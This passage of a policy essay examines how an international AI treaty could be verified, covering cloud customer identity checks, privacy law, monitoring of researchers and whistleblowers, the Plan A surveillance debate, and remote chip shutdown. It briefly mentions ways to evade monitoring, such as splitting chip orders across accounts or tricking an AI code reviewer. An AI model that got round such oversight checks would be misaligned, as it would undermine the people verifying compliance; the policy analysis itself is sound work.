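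The United States did adopt some identity checks in January 2026, but for a different purpose. Alexander describes them as rules that make chipmakers obtain "bank-style" identity checks from their customers, and from their customers' customers. This makes them sound broader than they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200. Before the rule, the bureau presumed that it would refuse a licence. It now considers each case individually if the exporter meets certain conditions. The ones that concern customers are:

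- The exporter must submit a description of how the buyer checks its customers' identities, so as to keep out military and intelligence users and other prohibited parties.
- The exporter must list any intended remote users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't transfer models trained on them to users whom the licence doesn't disclose, unless the bureau authorises it.

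The rule doesn't require anyone to report what customers ask or upload. But it sets no minimum size for the remote users who must be listed, so a Chinese clinic that planned to rent one exported chip would have to be listed alongside a large AI company. A treaty could easily avoid this by requiring providers to report only customers above a certain number of chips. It would then need a way to recognise a developer that split its order among many small accounts. Providers could look for accounts that share a payer or exchange a lot of data, which they could do without reading the data.

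### A hospital and an AI company

Suppose two customers rent chips in a monitored data centre with 20,000 H100s. A hospital uses eight of them to look for tumours in scans. An AI company rents 10,000 for three months to train a model.

| | Hospital | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| What the cloud provider already knows | name, payments, eight chips, hours of use | name, payments, 10,000 chips, a long training run |
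| What it would report under a size threshold | nothing | identity, number of chips, dates, estimated FLOP |
| What a verifier learns under a training cap | that declared inference matches the records | that the run matches the records and is below the cap |
| What enters the trusted cluster | perhaps a scan, or an hour of scans | segments of code, training data and weights |
| What a ban on certain uses adds | a program, or a person, checks requests | the same, for the finished model's customers |

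The hospital's single server does 1/2,500 of the site's work. If the verifier draws 300 records, there is about an 11% chance that at least one comes from the hospital. That record would contain an hour of patients' scans if each record covers a whole server, or a single scan if each covers one request.

The hospital may lose more privacy than its size suggests. Some chips can keep a customer's data encrypted so that even the cloud provider can't read it. If the provider had to store readable records, it would create a readable copy of the scans that doesn't exist today. A hospital that uses these chips would have good reason to insist on keeping the records itself.

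If a hospital trains its own model on eight H100s, a run of more than about a month would exceed 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's draft would then give the coalition's staff supervised access to the training data, in this case the hospital's patient scans. Baker and colleagues' scheme would leave the hospital's training alone.

The AI company would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 42 minutes at 40% of peak speed, and 10^25 in 29 days, so it could hardly claim to be surprised that its identity was reported. Its training run also puts other people's privacy at stake. If the company trains on its users' chats, as the six developers in King and colleagues' study appear to do, the segments that enter the trusted cluster will include some of those chats.

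### Legal limits

American law makes it easier to inspect a data centre than to collect its customers' data. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the US Supreme Court let police inspect a car-dismantling yard without a warrant, because the trade was closely regulated and the law limited when inspectors could come and what they could examine. Congress could try to regulate large data centres in the same way, and inspections to count chips would fit those conditions fairly well.

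A list of cloud customers resembles a hotel's guest register. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The court also said it had recognised only four trades as closely regulated, and so subject to looser inspection rules: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car junkyards. A treaty could provide for this review by letting operators challenge a demand before a judge. This needn't give a cheat time to destroy evidence, because inspectors could seal the records until the hearing, much as the court suggested that police could guard a register. Customers may also have rights of their own. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court held that police generally need a warrant to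 get a person's phone-location history, even though the phone company holds it.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary, and it gives health data extra protection. Under the regulation, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. An AI treaty could provide that basis if the EU joined it, but a deal between only the United States and China would not. China's Personal Information Protection Law similarly forbids companies to give personal data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

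EU law limits how much user data a treaty could require data centres to keep. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for between six months and two years. Those records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. A duty to keep the full text of everyone's chatbot conversations would be harder to defend. The EU could not avoid these limits by putting the duty in a treaty, because in 2017 the same court blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data until negotiators changed it. For European data centres, drawing a sample quickly and deleting the rest therefore looks much safer legally than keeping everything for a later challenge.

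## Monitoring researchers and employees

The checks described so far concern chips and what they compute. MIRI's draft also restricts some research, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within a compute limit. To verify that restriction, inspectors would have to monitor people too.

### Why a compute limit may not be enough

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but think the treaty needs such restrictions because algorithmic progress, whether steady or sudden, would make its compute limits obsolete. They add that an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly affect it.

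The importance of monitoring researchers depends on how long the treaty has to last. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that they would probably need some research restrictions to hold back progress for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic for a treaty with a generous safety margin. If negotiators set a cap ten times lower than they thought necessary, and progress was threefold each year, the margin would last about two years. A two-year treaty could then do without research restrictions. Scher and colleagues themselves say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough.

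Limits on chips might also slow progress without a research ban, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The evidence is mixed, as Scher (2026) explains in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Barnett studied the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half of them had taken fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. A treaty that left clusters of 16 unmonitored would not hinder that work. But Gundlach and others found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training, so a researcher with a few chips could not tell how well they worked. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute would slow research.

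A legal ban would slow algorithmic progress further. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its present level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold saving in compute would take at least 42 years, compared with about four at the threefold yearly rate. It would probably take less time than that, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first. For a simulator of distributed training, Rahman assumed that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year under a strict treaty, which would bring the hundredfold saving in about 11 years.

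The argument about other approaches to AI has the least evidence. Scher and colleagues point out that today's models learn from far more data than people do. This suggests that better algorithms exist, but it doesn't suggest that anyone is close to finding them.

Other proposals stop short of a ban. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post about Plan A, favours openness, so that people could learn which research is frightening and stop doing it. States would not have to define forbidden knowledge in advance, but openness could spread the methods a ban is meant to contain. IFP wants the United States and China to draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, as part of preparing to "pace" AI research that AI systems do themselves. Such research runs in data centres, so inspectors could check much of it by monitoring chips.

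### What MIRI's draft would restrict

MIRI has published two versions of its proposed treaty article on research. The version in Scher and colleagues' paper covers only research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Article VIII, on the website for MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much broader.

| Field | Website version | Paper version |
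|---|---|---|
| Methods for training frontier models | any gain in capability or efficiency | significant gains towards superintelligence, or dramatic savings in compute |
| Distributed training | all methods | methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities |
| Training on consumer hardware | methods optimised for it | methods designed to evade the compute thresholds |
| AI beyond machine learning | all research | only research that materially advances towards superintelligence |
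| AI chips | better manufacturing; faster or more efficient designs | the same |

More efficient chips are on the list partly because they use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

The paper explicitly permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, if it doesn't advance general abilities. A student developing a new kind of logic-based program for timetabling trains would probably be allowed to continue under the paper's version. The same project could be restricted under the website version because it is AI research outside machine learning.

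In both versions, restricted research is either "controlled" or "banned". States must monitor controlled research and open it to the treaty body's Research Controls division. They must prevent banned research and may not assist it by funding, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made the list of prohibited assistance long so that nobody could evade the ban by dividing the work, for instance by having a company in one country hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

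The division would decide which research was controlled and which was banned, and could move the boundary later. Researchers could ask the division for a ruling. But neither version specifies the initial boundary, and Scher's paper on verification doesn't settle it either. This is a serious gap, since a researcher could face prison for work on the wrong side of the boundary.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

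Scher, one of the draft's authors, lists 28 measures that could help verify a research ban. He sorts them by what they target, such as secret projects or declared companies, while the table groups them by whom they affect.

| Who is affected | Measures | What inspectors or investigators would see |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and owners of models or chips | monitoring chip design tools and chip factories; testing models for unexplained gains; classifying what chips do; allowing only approved models; three measures to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading | mostly machines, products and security arrangements |
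| Developers, through their work | automated code review; checking training runs for new methods; checking training data; keeping records; registering research plans; review before publication | code, experiments and unpublished papers |
| Staff of declared organisations | signed statements of compliance; training in the rules; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; secured workplaces | conduct at work |
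| Possible witnesses | whistleblower programmes; interviews; lie detection; public orders from leaders to comply | what people know and are willing to say |
| Users of AI services | scanning requests and answers for restricted research | the content of conversations |
| Suspects and people near them | intelligence on known targets; searches for unknown ones; search warrants; sting operations | potentially messages, finances, files and homes |

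Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. For declared companies, he prefers automated code review and scanning of AI conversations, with people looking only at flagged cases. He also values checking the methods used in monitored training runs, because a group that had made a discovery on a few hidden chips would want a large cluster to exploit it. Inspectors there could notice an unfamiliar algorithm.

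He doubts that all of this is ready. Whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements could start easily, though signed statements would do little against a competent cheat. Many of the checks on chips need years of development. Inspectors would have to make sure that the code review happened every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI. A model's test scores can't prove a breach, because researchers are poor at predicting what a given training run will produce.

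He also warns that governments could use some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and he is unsure how easy verification would be. The hardest problem is a secret data centre. Once AI systems can do research, a violator with such a site would need few human experts, so there would be fewer people to watch. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral objections than monitoring people, but AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find.

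For now, the relevant group is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. If an interviewer can see four people a day for 200 days a year, 13 interviewers could question the 5,000 staff twice a year. Questioning all the conference attendees twice a year would take 175 interviewers. Interviews could not be used to check a rule that applied to everyone who can write AI software.

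The draft would also track where former frontier researchers work. Its precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A halt would put many researchers out of work, and paying them to do something else is less intrusive than watching them.

### What whistleblowers could reveal

A large AI project has many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini. Engineers might notice that a declaration misdescribes a model's training. Construction workers, electricians and purchasing staff might know about a data centre that the state never declared. Whistleblowers can therefore help check compliance with rules on chips as well as research.

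If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report from 287 such people is 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people who each have a 0.1% chance, it is 2%. A state planning a violation would choose the second arrangement, which is why Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these programmes unclear. Automation would help such a state by reducing the number of people it needs.

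Online reporting is also risky for an employee whose government may be watching her screen. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the inspected party regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier has secured, perhaps near their office. Each visitor would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not reveal who had reported something. A chipmaker with 100,000 employees could not practically send all of them, so the visits would concentrate on those most likely to know something.

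An employee may hold useful evidence without knowing that anyone has broken a rule. During the visit, she could read the parts of her employer's declaration that concern her own work. If it listed a cluster as answering customers' queries throughout March, when she had been using that cluster to train a model, she could report the discrepancy. A representative of each side would be in the room, but neither would see her screen. The verifier would receive a hash of the declaration to confirm that she had read the same version the verifier had been given.

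To protect the company, the two sides would agree beforehand what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a suspected violation and where to look for evidence, but could not hand over code or model weights. The company could ask employees afterwards whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets, though it could also use those conversations to intimidate employees.

### Retaliation and false reports

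Under MIRI's draft, states may not dismiss, prosecute, threaten or imprison a whistleblower who reports in good faith, and the protection extends to family and close associates. Contracts that forbid such reports would be void. States would also offer whistleblowers asylum, which is essential when the employer is the government, because courts that the government controls offer little protection.

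American law leaves gaps in whistleblower protection even in the easier case of a private employer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry AI employees come from legal work. A treaty would close part of this gap by making the work it forbids illegal, but employees worried about permitted research would gain no protection.

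California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026. Covered developers must provide an anonymous way to report, and once an employee shows a violation, the company must prove it had legitimate reasons for its conduct, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. But late amendments narrowed who is protected, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A federal bill would cover current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

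Paying whistleblowers could encourage more reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But Scher and colleagues note that paying people to report their own country may look like paying them to betray it. People may also invent violations to collect a reward, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report.

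A false report could still do harm, since inspectors might enter an innocent laboratory and see its secrets. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country, so a rival could waste some of them by planting false reports. A true report might not lead to an inspection, because the draft requires the Executive Council to agree unanimously to each one. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, although doing so would look suspicious.

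### Interviews and lie detection

Interviews reach employees who do not intend to report anything. Inspectors could ask several engineers separately what they worked on in a given month, then compare their answers with each other and with company records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview facility staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, and recommends neutral venues and guarantees of safety.

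Scher and colleagues would let the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect a Chinese engineer from American pressure, but he would find it hard to report a secret Chinese project with a Chinese official listening. Baker and colleagues' private visits avoid this problem. A recording that both sides could open only after a complaint might protect the engineer from both governments, if he trusted them not to open it early.

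A reliable lie detector would make interviews much stronger, because people who have agreed on a story may lie successfully. Baker and colleagues nevertheless decline to recommend developing one because of its potential for abuse. They might fear that a government would use it to question dissidents about their friends, or that a company would use it to find out which employee had spoken to inspectors. The technology would also still exist after the treaty ended.

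Scher includes lie detection in his catalogue and suggests that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown the tests to be reliable for screening. Most of the people flagged could also be innocent. If ten of 5,000 researchers were guilty, and a test caught 80% of the guilty but wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent, it would flag eight violators and 499 innocent people.

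### An employee, a professor and a hobbyist

Suppose an engineer at a declared AI company tests a new training method on 1,000 H100s for a week. At 40% of peak speed, the test uses about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's draft would require approval for a run of that size, so inspectors would see the code and could recognise the new method. They would have little need to read her messages or visit her home. But if she had first tried the idea on eight chips in a friend's office, inspectors would not have learned about it until she moved to the large cluster. Baker and colleagues' scheme has no research ban, and both experiments would be too small for it to cover.

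A professor needs no chips to prove that a model could learn equally well from a tenth of the data. The website version of the draft would probably restrict her theorem, and the paper's version might if the saving in compute were dramatic. If the treaty body classed the work as banned, she could not publish or teach it. Scher suggests that high-risk researchers submit their results for review before publication, perhaps to an automated system. Even a quick review would give officials a veto over academic work, and they would often have to guess, because nobody can reliably predict what a theorem will lead to.

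The United States has restricted the spread of technical knowledge before, but its experience doesn't show that such restrictions work well or are constitutional. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Until 1996 the United States also classed some encryption methods as military goods and restricted their export. A better model for universities may be the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But a voluntary rule gives a rival state little assurance that researchers are following it.

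A hobbyist who posts code that makes small models train faster on gaming cards is another doubtful case. The website version would restrict methods optimised for consumer hardware, however modest the gain. The paper's version would probably leave him alone unless he had designed the code to evade the treaty's thresholds. Inspectors could find the code by searching public websites, as the IAEA collects published scientific papers. They would not need to enter his home, but officials would still be monitoring what people say in public. Other users might also copy the code before anyone asked him to remove it. If he had not posted it, investigators could find it only by searching his computer. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such searches.

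States could avoid most of these intrusions by restricting only experiments above a certain size, perhaps the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft requires approval. Inspectors would review code and methods on monitored clusters, watch chip designers and factories, and listen to employees who came forward. They would not monitor theorems, lectures or hobbyists' code. Researchers could still make and publish the many discoveries that need only a few chips, but could not lawfully test them at scale without review. The compute limits would probably become outdated sooner than under a full research ban, so states would have to renegotiate them more often or accept a shorter treaty.

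## Whether limited monitoring would stay limited

Many people object that a treaty able to monitor AI chips would need a surveillance state, or would create one. Supporters reply that chip monitoring is ordinary industrial regulation. Their reply depends on four claims:

1. The rules apply to a small number of chip factories and data centres.
2. Households stay outside them.
3. The line between large clusters and household computers can last.
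4. Governments will not use the new powers for anything else.

Drafters can write a treaty that leaves households alone when it takes effect. Any claim about how long that limit will last, or what later governments will do with their powers, is a prediction.

### What Plan A would require

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, and an argument about surveillance followed. Scott Alexander's defence of the plan, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the duties it would place on the industry:

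- Factories that make AI chips would register with their government and accept inspections.
- Buyers would do the same, and would need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres would register, pass inspections and protect themselves against hackers.
- Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove what code they run.
- The chips would eventually contain software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time.

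Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them. This supports the claim that the rules apply to few sites.

He compares the plan with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and prove that they can keep thieves out. Pharmacies also enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can read. Xanax still costs only about $14 a month. Doctors and patients put up with forms and occasional shortages, but the rules haven't created a dystopia.

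The comparison is fair for factories and warehouses, but the prescription database is a less reassuring precedent. Oregon set up its database mainly as a health tool. In 2017 a US appeals court ruled that the Drug Enforcement Administration could obtain its records with a subpoena, although state law required a court order. Conversations passing through a data centre often contain information as personal as a prescription, though a register of chips would not.

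Alexander concedes three drawbacks. The chip industry, now about as heavily regulated as the average American industry, would join the most regulated 5%. He calls this a rough estimate, and he first guessed the increase would be smaller. Governments might also tax consumer hardware for a while if production grew quickly. After 2030, the two countries would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

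### The critics and the authors' reply

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that free countries already accept worse intrusions through taxation, drug laws and pandemic rules. This comparison is a good answer to the charge that chip rules amount to dictatorship, but it does little to reassure people who fear that new powers will last, because Mowshowitz himself would like to roll back many of the existing ones.

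Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that Plan A's verification would detect a state breaking the deal but would not prevent a government from abusing its powers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the President can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. It argues that network taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments could check what only Washington can see now.

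The government now usually has to ask a company for its customers' records, and the company can refuse and go to court. A monitoring tap that produced readable data could let the government get this information without asking. Publishing the code that trains a model would help outsiders find a dangerous project, but it wouldn't show them whether officials were reading people's chats.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* develops the privacy objection furthest. It predicts that optical taps in the data centres would make almost everything that passes through them available to governments in readable form. The plan also assumes that AI will do most of the world's work. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs in the plan's version of 2036–37. The few buildings that inspectors visit would therefore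 handle most of what people write, design and plan. The open-weight ban would also stop people from avoiding the taps by running a new advanced model on their own machines.

The critic also points out that Plan A has elaborate measures to stop either country from leaving the deal, but few to make governments keep their promises to delete users' data. The United States would have strong reason to object if China hid a training run, but China would have little reason to care if the US government read Americans' conversations. Governments could therefore stop following the privacy rules while the rest of the treaty kept working.

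One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be even worse without a deal. They argued that under Plan A, more companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public could see how it was trained, which would make AI harder for governments and companies to abuse. The author accepted that the two countries might start with Plan A and then drop the privacy rules, but said that this concern also counted against the alternatives, and that only a complete shutdown of AI development could plausibly be less worrying. The author added that the plan would still work without the open-weight ban, so negotiators could give up the ban.

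Even the exception for a shutdown is doubtful. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, predicts that slowing AI progress tenfold under a near-total halt would require "fairly massive and intrusive" surveillance because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be so unclear.

The strength of the reply depends on what would happen without a treaty. If companies are about to build superintelligence, the alternative to Plan A may be one company or government controlling it. If progress is slower, the alternative is closer to the present, and Plan A looks much more intrusive. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said he was closer to the plan in the first case and would side with the critics in the second, but didn't know which was true.

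He suggested that the two sides agree in advance on alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement. Waiting for such an event would also make verification harder, because chips sold before the treaty are the hardest to find. States could start a register of chips early and keep more intrusive measures for later.

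### Locks on home computers

Some of Alexander's readers objected most to the idea of redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI. One had built a home computer from cheap old server parts and wanted to keep doing this with today's expensive hardware once it became affordable. This reader already avoided graphics cards with built-in limits on cryptocurrency mining and didn't want a chip that controlled what its owner could do.

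In 2021 NVIDIA began selling gaming cards that it had limited to mining Ethereum's currency at about half speed. It soon released a driver that accidentally removed the limit from one model, and miners later found ways around the limits on other models. A lock against AI training would face the same attacks for as long as ordinary people owned the chips.

A lock doesn't have to report anything, so Alexander is right that it isn't surveillance. But it would still restrict every household that bought the chip, including those with no interest in AI. The claim that households stay outside the rules would then be false, even if nobody inspected a home.

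The reader would accept rules that covered only hardware too powerful to run at home, provided the threshold rose as technology improved. That would protect hobbyists, but the safe threshold falls as algorithms improve.

### How long the line could last

A threshold can come to cover more people without anyone lowering it. Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. That sum was then worth more than $70,000 in today's money, so inflation has extended the rule to transactions of much lower real value. A fixed limit on computing power would likewise cover more people as chips became cheaper.

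In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander concedes that a deal between rivals who don't trust each other becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on hardware that a university could afford, because anyone might hide a few such computers. Preventing this altogether could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower economic growth. Plan A instead aims to finish the necessary safety work before then. AI development would pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and those AIs would be used to work out how to make more powerful systems safe, perhaps by 2040.

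The claim that the line can last therefore depends on safety research finishing before small computers become dangerous. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved the problem. Small computers could become dangerous during a long pause, and governments would then have to choose between ending the treaty and monitoring much smaller computers.

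In the scenario in *Plan A by AI 2040*, monitoring also spreads beyond chips. To prevent a new arms race, participating countries restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones and monitor them much as they monitor data centres. They also limit the number of robots, with an American limit of 80 million in 2032. *Plan A* proposes this expansion openly, so it isn't an abuse of power, but monitoring covers only "a few factories and data centres" in the plan's early years.

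### The case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes circumstances that might justify surveillance of everyone. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if people could make a nuclear bomb at home by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

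His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, police can't reliably stop people from preparing crimes in secret, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. There would be one attempt a year on average, and a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. If surveillance stopped 99% of attempts, the chance of a catastrophe over 50 years would still be about 39%. A system that covered only large buildings would barely reduce this risk.

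Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts officials to anything suspicious. He gives this as an example of what might be necessary, and warns that it could also help a tyrant.

Some of his other examples involve only powerful states, which may destroy each other because none dares to hold back. These states need a way to make and enforce agreements, but they don't need to watch every citizen. A race between two countries to build superintelligence in enormous data centres is much closer to this kind of danger.

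The case for Bostrom's panopticon, unlike the case for cluster monitoring, assumes that small actors can cause the catastrophe. Inspectors don't need to monitor homes if causing it takes thousands of AI chips. But if a few people with ordinary computers could do it, monitoring large clusters would leave most of the danger in place, and the argument for surveillance of everyone would become much stronger.

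Small actors might not need to train anything. A terrorist group could run a model trained by someone else, using far fewer chips than the training took. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Before searching homes for such models, governments could stop companies from releasing them, which is one reason for Plan A's open-weight ban. They could also prepare better for pandemics and cyberattacks, as Buterin recommends, which would help whether or not superintelligence is near.

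A more efficient training method would be harder to contain. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A expected researchers to find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict teaching and publishing about such algorithms. A Plan A co-author replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it if there was enough political support. People who think small actors will soon be dangerous tend to find limits on data centres inadequate, even if they don't want a surveillance state.

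### Whether governments would find other uses

Governments often find new uses for records they already have. American banks send the Treasury's financial-crime agency roughly four million reports of suspicious activity a year. McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that the agency reads almost none of them, but that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents search the database about a million times a year. This shows how heavily a second agency can use a database once it has access, although we can't tell from the total how many searches concerned immigration, because ICE also investigates money laundering.

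AI makes old records more useful because it can read what officials never had time to read. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense fell out with Anthropic, partly because the company would not let it use Claude for domestic surveillance. Yank-Jacobs (2026) cites reporting that the department wanted to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches. A government that wanted to analyse such data would probably also be interested in stored chatbot conversations.

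International inspections have usually met resistance from host governments rather than grown beyond their agreed limits. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and Iraq obstructed inspectors whose teams the CIA had infiltrated. Because the host can refuse entry, inspectors can do little to expand their own powers. The greater risk to ordinary people under an AI treaty would come from their own government, which would run the national register, carry out many of the searches and have courts and police to enforce its demands.

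### Switching chips off

Monitoring lets a verifier see what a data centre has done, while remote shutdown lets someone turn it off. Both may use the same equipment, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes hardware as a way to monitor, regulate and control AI. An operator can correct a misread power meter the next day by producing its records, but wrongly switching off chips would immediately affect every hospital or bank that relies on them. However, officials could misuse monitoring in secret for years, whereas everyone would notice a shutdown.

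Under Plan A, the United States and China could each disable the other's chips, but would lose their own when the other side retaliated. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Each country is supposed to keep the deal for fear of losing its own chips.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this probably would not be stable. If the American economy depended on AI chips more than China's did, China might gain by triggering a shutdown of everyone's chips. China might also fear that an erratic American president would trigger one over something unrelated to AI. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. A dangerous AI project gives no such clear signal, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree.

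A government that could disable individual customers' access might also use the switch against its own people, for example by cutting off an opposition party or a newspaper. Buterin prefers a switch that can only stop everything, because whoever uses it suffers too. But nobody could reasonably use such a switch against a minor violation. Hackers who stole the keys could stop an economy's computers or demand a ransom.

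Requiring both countries to agree to a shutdown would prevent most misuse. Suppose each government had a 2% chance each year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason. If either could act alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown within ten years would be about 33%. If both had to agree, and decided independently, it would be about 0.4%. But a country that was breaking the treaty could then veto its own punishment. Suppose instead that a third, equally reliable body also had a vote, and any two of the three could act. The chance would then be about 1.2%. In practice it would be higher, because all three might believe the same false alarm.

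A treaty that only caps training runs may not need a remote switch. A run of 10^25 FLOP occupies 10,000 H100s for about a month. If inspectors could reach the site and stop the run within three days of a warning, only about a tenth of its computation would be done in that time. With 100,000 chips, the whole run would take less than three days, so inspectors might arrive too late. States could therefore post inspectors at the largest sites, with authority to have the power cut after joint approval.

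### Safeguards

A treaty that defines its scope with numbers and specific lists, instead of broad phrases, would be harder to reinterpret. After the attacks of September 2001, Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the US government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court later accepted that this covered records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public found out in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise this bulk collection. A treaty could instead cover clusters above a stated size and list the facts a verifier may check.

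Plan A is weak on this point. In its scenario, the two countries disagree about whether to ban AI that keeps learning after release, and their presidents settle it by bargaining and threatening each other. The critic says that an agreement should include a procedure for settling such disputes. One author replied that they would welcome a better structure, but that even this loose arrangement would be better than none.

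Narrow-purpose equipment, such as the devices proposed in *Verification for International AI Governance*, can also limit the treaty's scope. A power meter can't be used to read conversations, even if a later government orders it. With an optical tap that copies all the traffic, keeping the monitoring limited depends much more on users following the rules.

Joint approval should be required for new uses of the monitoring system as well as for enforcement. This would protect each state from the other, but would do little for citizens if both governments wanted more surveillance. Also requiring approval from countries with strong privacy laws before any expansion could help protect citizens, though the United States and China might not accept that.

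Bans on other uses of the data work better when they are law from the start. Singapore's government promised in 2020 that its Covid-19 app would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it admitted that police could use the data in criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. German law, by contrast, allows the cameras and records of the motorway lorry toll to be used only for the toll. In 2013, federal police caught a lorry driver who had been shooting at other vehicles, but they had to set up their own number-plate cameras to do it. An AI treaty could require each member to pass a similar law that also bars courts from accepting the data as evidence in unrelated cases.

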